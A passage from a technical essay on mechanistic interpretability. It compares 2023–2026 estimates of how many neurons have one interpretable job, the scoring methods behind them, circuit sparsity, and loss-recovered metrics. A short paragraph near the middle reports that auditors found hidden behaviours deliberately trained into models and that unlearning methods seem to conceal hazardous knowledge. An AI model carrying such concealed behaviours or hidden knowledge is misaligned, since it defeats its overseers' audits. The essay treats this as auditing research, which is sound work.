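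### From a neuron to a score

Most studies follow roughly the same procedure. The researcher draws a unit, such as a neuron or an autoencoder feature, runs the model on a large body of text and collects the passages that activate the unit most. A person or a language model reads some of these passages and writes a description, such as "mentions of the *Titanic*". The researcher then tests the description on other passages.

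The easier test is detection. A judge reads the description and a mixture of passages, and has to say which ones activate the unit. In simulation, the judge has to predict the activation on every token. The usual score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guesses unrelated to the truth. Here is an invented example for one short passage:

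| Token | The | Titanic | sank | near | an | iceberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The judge found the most important token, missed a weaker response to "sank" and wrongly predicted one to "iceberg". The correlation between the predicted and real activations is 0.79, so the predictions account for 62% (0.79 squared) of the variation in the real activations. In a detection test, the judge would get full marks for the same passage, because it would only have to say that the neuron fires somewhere in it.

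Detection scores also depend heavily on which non-activating passages the test includes. Suppose a test of the *Titanic* neuron uses 50 passages about the *Titanic* and 50 random ones, and one of the random ones mentions a ship. A judge with the vague description "ships" would get 99 of the 100 right. If the researcher replaced the random passages with 50 about other ships, the same judge would get only 50 right.

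Even a good detection score may not carry over to ordinary text, where most neurons rarely fire strongly. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires strongly, but also 4,995 of the other 99,900, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be right.

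### What the surveys of 2023 and 2024 found

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) compared neurons with autoencoder features in a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. A rater scored randomly chosen neurons and features from 0 to 14 without knowing which were which. The rater gave points for their confidence in an interpretation, for how well the activating passages and the effects on the output fitted it, and for how specific it was. Features scored far higher than neurons. The median neuron scored 0, which Cammarata explains means that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

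In the same year, OpenAI's *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the procedure and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron from a few passages that strongly activated it, then used the description to simulate the neuron's activations. By the most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the count as 5,203 neurons whose descriptions captured more than half of the variance.

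That measure mixed passages that strongly activated the neuron with random ones. When OpenAI scored the same descriptions on random passages alone, only 732 neurons, or 0.2%, reached the threshold. Changing the passages reduced the estimate by a factor of seven.

A low score could result from the neuron, the description or the simulator. GPT-4 saw only a handful of passages and may have missed a simple pattern, so the 1.7% is closer to a lower limit on the share of neurons that somebody could describe than to an estimate of that share. It did, however, agree with other evidence at the time. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that every serious attempt to interpret the neurons of realistic image or text models had found polysemantic ones.

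Attention heads are few enough that researchers can inspect all of them. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of the attention layers and, for each head, checked whether the ten features to which it contributed most had a common theme. Only 14 heads seemed to have a single role, so the team estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles.

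The team looked at every head, so the estimate has no sampling error, but a head's top ten features are a rough guide to what it does. A head could have a single role in its top ten features and others further down the list. Conversely, a head that does one abstract job, such as copying whatever followed the last occurrence of a word, might seem to have ten roles because it contributes to features for ten different subjects.

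### The estimates of 2026

Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B are almost the reverse of these results, with about 90% of neuron poles having one main job, about 7% having two related jobs, and 2% to 4% not yet understood. The model has 3.3 million poles, so even the last group would contain between 65,000 and 130,000. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

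Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and lists several choices that affect the percentage, including how deep in the network the neurons are and how weak an activation has to be before an auditor ignores it. In sets of neurons that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. This standard is more lenient, because a neuron with two related functions passes it. Cammarata also says the samples were relatively small. If one had contained 30 randomly drawn neurons and 29 had passed, the Wilson interval would run from 83% to 99%.

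Sampling error on that scale can't explain the gap between 1.7% and 90%, because a random sample of only 20 neurons would be enough to tell them apart. The grading rule matters far more than the number of neurons, but "one main job" is hard to define.

Tigges and colleagues tried to define it by what a neuron does in the network. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced the small circuit around each firing of a neuron: which earlier neurons caused it and how its output affected later neurons. They grouped similar circuits into "modes", so two firings belong to the same mode if they play the same part in the computation, even if the texts look different. They found that most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the others.

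The modes of one neuron can still differ considerably. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. This neuron passes a test for one dominant mode. That is reasonable for describing its usual behaviour, but a safety auditor looking for rare behaviour would want to know about the tornado mode.

The team then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which it tested in three ways:

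- In detection, a judge with the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
- In simulation, the judge predicted the activations token by token where the neuron fired strongly. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- In input synthesis, an agent used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

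The 73% is a percentage of the repairable damage, not of all the damage from the ablation. If only 80% of the damage were repairable, for example, the simulation would have repaired 58% of the total. Also, the 73% figure is for strong firings, where the descriptions work best.

Input synthesis is the most impressive of the three results, because a badly wrong description would be unlikely to produce record activations. It also makes researchers somewhat less dependent on existing text. But an agent can succeed by finding a single thing that activates the neuron, so the test does little to show whether the description omits a second function. And if a neuron never fires strongly on the available text, as the 2032 detector might not, the agent has little to base a description on.

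Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at neurons' outputs instead. They used a tool called the J-lens to interpret the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

This does not mean that 99% of neurons are understood, because the 1% includes only neurons that contribute two unrelated concepts at once. It leaves out neurons whose output makes no sense to anybody. It also leaves out neurons whose positive pole adds one concept and whose negative pole adds another, since they never add both on the same token.

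The estimates differ in nearly every part of their design:

| Source | What it covered | What a unit had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | Random neurons in a one-layer model | Make sense to a rater | Median 0 out of 14 |
| OpenAI | All neurons in GPT-2 XL | Have a description that predicts about half of the variance | 1.7% |
| Kissane and colleagues | All attention heads in GPT-2 small | Contribute to ten features with a common theme | At most 10% |
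| Cammarata | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Have one main job | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Have one mode, or one that dominates | Most |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases of a neuron's contribution | Not add two unrelated concepts at once | About 99% or more |

Another difference is between units that researchers could describe and units they have described. The 1.7% refers to descriptions that existed and passed a test. Cammarata's 90% is an estimate, based on audits, of how many poles would turn out to have one main job if somebody looked at them. In the formula for U, the score eᵢ stays at zero for most of the 3.3 million poles until somebody writes their explanations. Agents could probably write all of them at some cost, so this is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023.

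### Why the figure rose from 1.7% to 90%

OpenAI and Cammarata studied different models and used different rules. Let S(model, rule) be the percentage of units in a model that pass a rule. The total rise is then

S(Qwen, 2026) − S(GPT-2, 2023) = [S(Qwen, 2023) − S(GPT-2, 2023)] + [S(Qwen, 2026) − S(Qwen, 2023)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model under OpenAI's rule, and the second is the effect of then changing the rule on the newer model. The left side is about 88 percentage points, but to split it a researcher would have to run OpenAI's old procedure on Qwen3-32B. If the result were 60%, most of the rise would come from better models, whereas a result of 5% would mean nearly all of it came from better tools and more lenient rules. The researcher should also apply the 2026 rule to GPT-2 XL, because newer tools might help some models more than others.

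Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes the earlier difficulty to architectural problems that overloaded the later layers, and thinks weak tools made those layers look less interpretable than they were. The result is good evidence that architecture can make a large difference to interpretability, though it is less clear how much of this carries over to language models.

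*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* fits the idea that older image models were messier. It compared two kinds of explanation of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. One was based on neurons and the other on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The neuron-based explanations reflected what the network does less well and were harder for people to understand.

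Size alone explains the rise poorly, at least on Cammarata's own theory. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. A neuron in a smaller version might cover all cars, while the larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If language models behaved the same way, the 512 neurons in Anthropic's one-layer model should have been coarse but understandable, but the rater found most of them baffling. Either the architecture made the neurons hard to understand, or the rater lacked the right tools, or small language models differ from small image models.

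#### Better tools

In an example from Cammarata, an older tool looked only at the preceding text to judge what the *Titanic* neuron responds to, and it reported several unrelated functions. In many of those passages, the neuron was actually detecting that "boat" was about to come next. The automatic description of the "John" neuron had a similar gap.

These individual examples don't show how often the older tools went wrong. But they show that part of the rise is a real gain in knowledge, because these neurons would have failed a test in 2023 and would rightly pass one now.

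Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether such readings are good enough to use. They picked neurons by the passages that activated them, their automatic descriptions and their J-lens readings, then used the chosen neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Choosing neurons by their descriptions would hardly have worked if the descriptions were mostly wrong. However, Shone and Dunlap needed only a few good neurons for each task, so their success doesn't show what a randomly drawn neuron would be like.

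Other researchers had begun to argue for studying neurons again before Cammarata's essay appeared. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, so a circuit built from neurons does not need to be larger than one built from features. They then built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. This work supports using neurons but not the 90% figure, because a small circuit can still consist of parts that nobody can describe.

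#### Poles and strong activations

OpenAI counted whole neurons, while Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. This makes little difference in GPT-2, because a neuron's activation can't fall below about −0.17, so in effect it has one pole. In Qwen3-32B, both signs can be large. Suppose a model has 100 neurons, each with two active poles, and 180 of the 200 poles have one main job. If the two poles of a neuron always do different things, no neuron has a single job, so the share with one job drops from 90% to 0% when we count neurons instead of poles.

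Counting poles is probably better than counting neurons, because the sign of an activation always tells a reader of a circuit which pole fired. An auditor who wants to count neurons could treat a neuron as understood only if the descriptions of both its poles pass. If 20 poles fail in a sample of 100 neurons, between 80 and 90 neurons count as understood, depending on how many of the failures fall on the same neurons.

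Weak activations are a bigger concern, because a neuron's strongest activations are often on closely related texts and the range widens as the activations get weaker. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that also activates, more weakly, on MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. Cammarata says that including such activations mostly adds related subjects and seldom makes a neuron unintelligible.

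Tigges and colleagues defend the focus on strong activations by measuring neurons' effects. Neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile on the positive side or below the 3rd on the negative side. A typical neuron therefore contributes little on most tokens, and a description of only its extreme activations still covers most of what it does. But a model has over a million neurons, and many tiny contributions could add up to something important. Testing one neuron at a time can't show whether they do, because that depends on their combined effect on the model's output.

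#### What counts as one job

The 2026 estimates are probably most lenient in how they treat related subjects. Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops, during training, offshoots of what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might reasonably report two unrelated functions rather than one that had broadened.

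This history may well be right, but it makes failure harder to define, because a grader with enough imagination can connect almost any two subjects through a chain of intermediate ones. The claim that a neuron's functions are related is only informative if the grader would sometimes reject the same claim about a fake neuron.

A simple control would be to mix the strongest passages of two unrelated neurons and present them as if they came from one. The grader should reject most of these mixtures. Suppose, though, that the grader accepts 95% of the poles that really have one main job and 50% of those that don't. By the formula for correcting for a lenient grader, an apparent 90% would then mean a true share of (0.90 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50), or 89%, which is almost the same. If the grader accepted 80% of the poles without one main job, the true share would fall to (0.90 − 0.80)/(0.95 − 0.80),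 or 67%.

A deeper difficulty is that researchers mean several things by "monosemantic", the usual word for a unit with one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in current use:

- The unit fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in ordinary language fits its behaviour.
- It plays one causal role in the model's computation.
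- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

The same unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron fails the first because it fires on unrelated texts, but it plausibly has a single role. The 2026 results rely on different criteria among the five, so they can't be counted as three confirmations of the same claim. Tigges and colleagues test mainly for a single causal role and a short description. Shone and Dunlap test whether the output carries one concept. Cammarata's "one main job" seems to draw on several criteria.

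Cammarata doesn't think the exact number matters much, but calls it a rough pointer and says early reviewers felt lost when it was removed. Cammarata thinks the important question is why jobs share a neuron, because only unrelated jobs would need untangling. A count of jobs is only indirect evidence on that question, because two related jobs and two unrelated ones both count as two.

#### The contrast with random text

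The 95% detection accuracy comes from tests against random text, which is the easiest contrast available. Most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, the American West or even geography, so a description of the Colorado neuron that got only the general subject right would do well. The figure therefore doesn't show that the descriptions are 95% correct, though people may easily read it that way. It also doesn't estimate how many neurons have one job.

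A test with near misses, such as passages about Utah or passages that activate neurons with similar descriptions, would be much more informative because the judge would have to rely on the specific content of the description. The simulation result partly makes up for the easy contrast, because the judge has to say which tokens in a Colorado passage activate the neuron and by how much. The 73% therefore deserves more attention than the 95%.

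### Disputes over "already clean"

Cammarata's essay, labelled "a working hypothesis", drew both extravagant praise and criticism. According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called it a major moment in the history of science. Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far, and that the good news had limits and was not a full solution.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely. Nanda also called the work interesting but said it does not significantly change the big picture of interpretability, *Media Monitor* reports. These objections are separate, since someone could accept that 90% of neuron poles have one main function and still think the field's main problems lie elsewhere, for example in how neurons combine.

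When Chris Potts complained in October that the essay was little more than a hunch, the evidence consisted mostly of examples and preliminary audits. His complaint is weaker now that Tigges and colleagues have published measurements, although Cammarata is one of the authors and all five work at Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap, from outside the company, came to a similar view of neurons. Potts also complained that the essay makes the underlying problems no easier, and that is still true. The new tests show that agents can describe single neurons, but a description of each part doesn't explain how the parts produce an answer.

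#### Where superposition might remain

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, a model could use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that if superposition were everywhere, its interference would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved.

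The need for compression is also much greater in the residual stream, according to Linsefors. In Qwen3-32B, all 64 layers use the stream's 5,120 dimensions to pass on results from 1.6 million neurons. The neurons can therefore have separate functions, but their outputs have to share a much smaller space.

Linsefors also cites a method from Goodfire that splits a network's parameters into subcomponents. It found fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas we would expect more if there were superposition in the neurons. This is some evidence against superposition, but a method that missed some subcomponents would give the same result. Linsefors limits the argument to well-trained models that are close to their full capacity, since a network with spare capacity would not need to compress anything.

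If Linsefors is right, Cammarata and the defenders of superposition could both be partly right, and a sample of neurons would make the whole model look easier to understand than it is. Concepts would be easiest to separate in the neurons but would remain tangled in the residual stream, which every neuron and attention head reads from. The results of Kissane and colleagues suggest something similar, since most of the attention heads they inspected seemed to have several roles. But they studied a small, old model with the tools of 2024, and their low figure is open to the same doubts as OpenAI's.

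#### Neurons that look clean because of the router

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which blocks of neurons, or experts, process each token. If the router sends mostly legal vocabulary to one expert, the neurons there will seem to specialise in law partly because of the routing, even if they would respond to many other things.

inneratom-ai tested this in two such models. On the tokens that the router sent them, the experts' neurons looked unusually selective, with their strongest activations on few distinct tokens. The team then grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar items together, and looked at the neurons within those groups. They appeared almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent cleanness came from the sorting.

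The finding might not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues used. The team has not yet run the check on it, and its router's choices depend much less on which token it is handling. The objection also barely affects Cammarata's 90%, because Qwen3-32B has no router. An expert's neurons normally receive only the tokens that the router sends, so a description that holds for those tokens is accurate for the model as it runs, though it may fail if a researcher sends the expert other tokens.

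inneratom-ai has also announced a labelling study to test the 90% directly. Such a study would be most useful if the graders had not written the descriptions, didn't know which units were real neurons and which were fake mixtures, and also graded a sample from GPT-2 XL. Two hundred poles from each model would be plenty. The margin of error would be at most 7 points for either, and the comparison would show how much of the rise since 2023 remains when the same people apply the same rule to both.

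## From understood neurons to understood outputs

Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job does not imply that anyone could explain 90% of a model's outputs. The two percentages would be similar if a single neuron determined each token, but every token depends on many neurons. The more neurons a token depends on, the more likely it is that nobody understands some of them, and the more connections there are to explain.

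### How many neurons a token needs

When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, loss rose by just 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, that rise would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

But the 7.8% understates how many neurons the model needs, because it leaves out the shared expert, the block of neurons that is always on. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. These figures fit a shared expert of about 512 neurons per layer, since (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) is 18%. Keeping the whole shared expert is unnecessary, though. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed only 12% of them, or about 550 per layer, to stay within the same rise in loss.

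Experts may also be an easy case. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) compared them with the MLPs of dense models, which have no router. It used sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from only a few neurons. Expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and the gap was wider in models that sent each token to a smaller fraction of their experts.

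The pattern in Gemma 3, where larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, also appeared in the three other dense families that inneratom-ai tested:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 4.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 3.7× |
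| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 2.7× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.8× |

The last column is calculated from the others and assumes steady growth within each family. Gemma 3 stands out partly because its largest model is 100 times the size of its smallest, whereas the Granite models cover only a fourfold range. The families still differ after this adjustment for size range, so the table is a poor basis for predicting how many neurons a much larger model would need.

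All these counts are upper limits. The test ranks neurons by how strongly they fire, but a neuron can fire strongly and have little effect on the output. Ranking neurons by their effects might find a smaller set that works equally well. Setting the other neurons to their averages instead of zero might shrink the set further.

### How much of the whole network a prediction uses

Counting neurons leaves out attention. *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) includes it by treating each model as a graph whose edges are operations at particular positions in the text. An edge might be an MLP's update to one token's vector, or what an attention head moves from one token to another. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about 5 million edges on a 100-token prompt.

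They ran 13 models on 5,000 short fragments of Wikipedia. For each fragment, they kept only the edges that made large changes to a vector and compared the resulting predictions with the full model's. They measured the error by the total variation distance,

δ = ½ Σ |P(v) − P̂(v)|, summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

where P is the full model's probability and P̂ is the reduced model's. This is the amount of probability that one would have to move between tokens to turn one prediction into the other.

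The error fell roughly in a straight line as the number of edges grew. If a small part of the network computed nearly all of the output, the error would have dropped sharply once that part was included. In OLMo2-7B, 30% of the graph was enough to find the most likely token but reproduced only about the top 20% of the probability. Kervadec and colleagues concluded that language models generally use dense computation.

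A few months later, the same team's *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) reported "pervasive sparsity". About 0.1% of the graph was enough to recover the most likely token, and about 1% reproduced 40% to 60% of the probability. The team used ten models and somewhat longer passages, but the most likely reason for the change is a better search. The old method kept every connected edge above a fixed size, whereas the new one compares each edge with the others that feed into the same point and repeatedly adds the most important available edge until it reaches a set number of edges.

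The part of the graph needed to find the top token shrank by a factor of roughly 300, mostly, it seems, because the researchers used a different search method. "Dense" and "sparse" can therefore describe the search method as much as the model, and a better search might find even smaller subgraphs.

Even the sparse result leaves a lot to explain. In the 5-million-edge example, 0.1% of the edges is about 5,000 operations. Each MLP update counts as one operation, even though it combines the outputs of thousands of neurons. Recovering more than about 60% of the probability takes around ten times as many edges as the first 1%. The smallest subgraphs also capture shallow statistics such as how common each word is, so explaining these subgraphs might account for little of the model's gain over a word-frequency baseline.

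Many of the same components appear in the core on different inputs, so researchers trying to explain it would not have to start afresh with every prompt. In Qwen3-14B-Base, the most frequently used 20% of components account for 80% of the core's edges across the whole dataset. But a component that a model uses for almost everything may reveal little about any one task, as Li and Subramani found with circuits.

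Both papers found that the amount of computation varies with the input. Models use more of the graph for rare words and when their predictions are uncertain. In the first study, they also tended to use less as the context grew longer, and inputs that required more computation in one model tended to require more in others. An average over all tokens would probably combine a high share of explicable predictions among the easy ones with a much lower share among those that require the most skill.

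### Small circuits for narrow choices

Arora and colleagues needed far fewer neurons to explain a single grammatical choice. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured its preference for "have" over "has". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to that preference, kept the largest contributors and set the rest to their average values. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly.

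The much larger counts from inneratom-ai are consistent with this. Arora and colleagues' circuit has to explain only the choice between a singular and a plural verb, and the averages preserve much of what the sentences have in common. The loss depends on the probability of the actual next token, so a small set of neurons would have to get everything roughly right at once, including topic, style and grammar.

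The circuit also looks much bigger when one counts connections. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 neurons with the largest contributions and tried to remove the connections between them. They had to keep around 100,000 connections to preserve more than 80% of the model's preference. A researcher could plausibly read 200 neuron descriptions in a day, but not examine 100,000 connections.

For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they used the chat version of the same model. Their automatic method found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer. They then picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the steps that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For five of the six groups, changing the strength of the group's activations changed the model's top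 answer as expected. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

These interventions are strong evidence that single neurons can have important roles that people can understand. But the diagram leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, or 91%. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

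### Two calculations with a high share of understood neurons

Cammarata's audits left about 2% to 4% of neuron poles not yet understood. Suppose the figure is 3% in the largest Gemma 3 model, both overall and among the neurons a token needs. A neuron's activation has only one sign at a time, so each neuron uses one pole per token. About 8,600 of the 286,000 neurons a token needs would then be unexplained. With the same 3%, the smallest Gemma 3 model would have only about 420 unexplained neurons per token. To reach 420 in the largest model, researchers would have to understand 99.85% of the poles used on each token.

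The 3% comes from Qwen3-32B, and nobody has measured it in Gemma 3. Poles that nobody understands might also be more or less common among strongly active neurons than among other neurons.

If a single explanation needs k neurons, and researchers understand each with an independent probability p, the chance that they understand all of them is pᵏ. For 50 neurons and p = 0.9, that is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

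| Neurons the explanation needs | Chance that all are understood, p = 90% | Chance that all are understood, p = 97% | p needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 93.3% |
| 23 | 9% | 50% | 97.0% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 22% | 98.6% |
| 257 | About 2 in a trillion | 0.04% | 99.7% |

The 97% column applies if poles with two related jobs also count as understood. The rows for 23 and 257 neurons correspond to the short and long versions of the Dallas circuit, so how many neurons the diagram includes matters more than whether p is 90% or 97%.

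### Why a partial account may still predict the output

Both calculations are probably too pessimistic about how often researchers could predict what a model will do.

One reason is that hard-to-understand neurons probably cluster in the same circuits. Suppose researchers understand each neuron with a probability of 99% in 80% of circuits, but only 54% in the other 20%. The average is still 90%, but they would understand all 50 neurons in about 48% of circuits, compared with 0.5% if every neuron independently had a 90% chance of being understood. If they understood either all or none of each circuit's neurons, the figure would be 90%. Nobody has measured how strongly the hard-to-understand neurons cluster, so the 90% for individual neurons is compatible with almost any share of fully understood circuits up to 90%.

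Requiring every neuron to be understood is also too strict for many purposes. Suppose 50 neurons each push the model towards one of two tokens, by random and independent amounts of the same typical size, and the model chooses the token with the larger total. A researcher knows exactly how hard 45 of them push and ignores the other five. If the totals follow a bell curve, the researcher will predict the wrong token with probability

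arcsin(√u)/π

where u is the unexplained share of the neurons. For u = 0.1, this is about 10%. The researcher never understands every neuron in such a circuit but can still predict the choice about 90% of the time. The formula doesn't depend on the number of neurons, so with 3% of them unexplained the error rate would be about 5.5%, whether the token depends on 286,000 neurons or 1,000.

This example is generous because it assumes that understanding a neuron means knowing its exact contribution, while a description such as "mentions of the *Titanic*" gives only a rough idea of that contribution. It also assumes that contributions simply add up. An error rate of 5.5% may be low enough for ordinary predictions, but it is far too high for somebody who needs to rule out a one-in-a-million failure.

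Neurons also differ greatly in how much they matter, and descriptions fit best when neurons fire strongly, which is when they matter most. The understood part of a model may therefore have more influence than its numerical share suggests. This applies less to the 8,600 neurons, because inneratom-ai had already discarded the weakest activations, though some of the remaining activations may still have very little effect.

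Shone and Dunlap give another reason to be hopeful. Facts in the models they studied depended on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. If these findings hold widely, researchers could understand an answer reasonably well by reading off what many neurons add to it, even if they could not explain some of those neurons.

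An auditor may not need a complete account of any output. In a second set of experiments, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into the model. It also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. However, having the original model makes the search much easier, because the auditor can concentrate on neurons that changed.

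### What descriptions of single neurons leave out

Even if researchers had an accurate description of every neuron, they would still have to explain how the neurons work together. Suppose one neuron detects Texas, another detects a request for a capital, and a third adds "Austin" to the prediction whenever its total input is above 1. If the two detectors each supply 0.6, the third neuron fires only when both are active. If they each supply 1.2, either is enough, so the third neuron adds "Austin" whenever Texas comes up. The labels "Texas", "capital" and "Austin" fit both networks. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know the connection strengths or test what happens when only one detector is active.

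The number of possible interactions rises much faster than the number of neurons. Among k neurons there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1,225 for 50 neurons and about 41 billion for 286,000. The neurons in most pairs presumably have a negligible effect on each other, but researchers still have to find the exceptions, and some interactions involve three or more neurons.

In their later work on automatic descriptions, Arora and colleagues say that researchers who have found and verified a circuit still need to work out what role each neuron plays, whether the steps amount to an algorithm that people can follow, and whether the circuit helps explain other outputs.

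The same paper shows how much a neuron's role can depend on distant parts of the text. The team picked 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and checked which earlier tokens had caused their strongest activations. The eight preceding tokens explained these activations well only in the first three layers. Attention heads bring information from further back to neurons in deeper layers. A neuron's effects can also be distant. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position than the one where the model made the prediction. Someone who reads only the words around an activation can therefore miss both its cause and its effect.

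Hundreds of neurons are hard to follow, so Arora and colleagues describe each one by the tokens that influence it and the outputs it influences, then sort those with similar roles into a few groups. But the grouping depends on the prompts. Because some neurons have more than one mode, two that belong together on questions about state capitals might do unrelated things on other prompts.

Changing how models are trained could reduce the number of interactions. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. For the same performance on a task, the circuits in such a model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. This suggests that much of the complexity of ordinary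 circuits is unnecessary for the tasks. But sparse training doesn't make existing models, whose neurons can have far more connections, any easier to explain.

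## Replacing parts of a model with their explanation and measuring the loss

Researchers can test how well they understand a group of components by replacing it with what their explanation says it does and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get. This tests all the interactions between the components at once and doesn't require deciding how many mechanisms the model contains. But the same increase in loss can give a score of 99% or 15%, depending on the scale used to convert it to a percentage.

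### Loss recovered and its baseline

The usual score is loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_explained) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the untouched model, L_ablated is the loss after ablating the part, and L_explained is the loss after replacing the part with its explanation. An explanation scores 100% if L_explained equals L_original and 0% if it equals L_ablated.

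Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0. Researchers replace its residual stream at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and the loss rises to 2.1. When they set the residual stream to zero instead, the loss is 12.0. The reconstruction scores (12.0 − 2.1)/(12.0 − 2.0), or 99%.

That score is high mainly because the zeroed model is so bad. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, giving every token the same probability produces a loss of ln 100,000, or 11.5. The zeroed model's loss is even higher, so even a poor replacement can score well. A replacement that predicted tokens using only their overall frequencies, with a loss of 7.0, would score 50%.

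Other ablations give other baselines. Here are some invented losses for the residual stream and for a single MLP layer, with an explanation that brings the loss to 2.1 in both cases:

| What replaces the ablated part | Residual stream: loss after ablation | Loss recovered | One MLP layer: loss after ablation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 12.0 | 99% | 2.5 | 80% |
| Its value on another text | 9.0 | 98.6% | 2.4 | 75% |
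| Its average value | 7.0 | 98% | 2.2 | 50% |

The choice matters more for the MLP layer because the model performs almost as well without it. Substituting the explanation raises the loss by 0.1 in every row, which is half of the increase from removing the layer in the bottom row and a fifth of it in the top row.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* argues for the middle row, which researchers call resampling. A part may never output zero or its average in normal use, so the rest of the model may respond oddly to those values. They also remove all variation in the part's output. For example, a model might have a backup part that works only when the main part outputs zero. Setting the main part to zero then switches on the backup, so the loss barely rises and the main part looks useless. A value from another text keeps the main part active but makes its output wrong for the current text, so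 the backup stays off and the loss shows how much the model relies on the main part.

### The same gap in training compute

A scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as developers spend more computing power, C, on training it. Suppose the law for this family of models is

L = 1.7 + k C^(−0.15)

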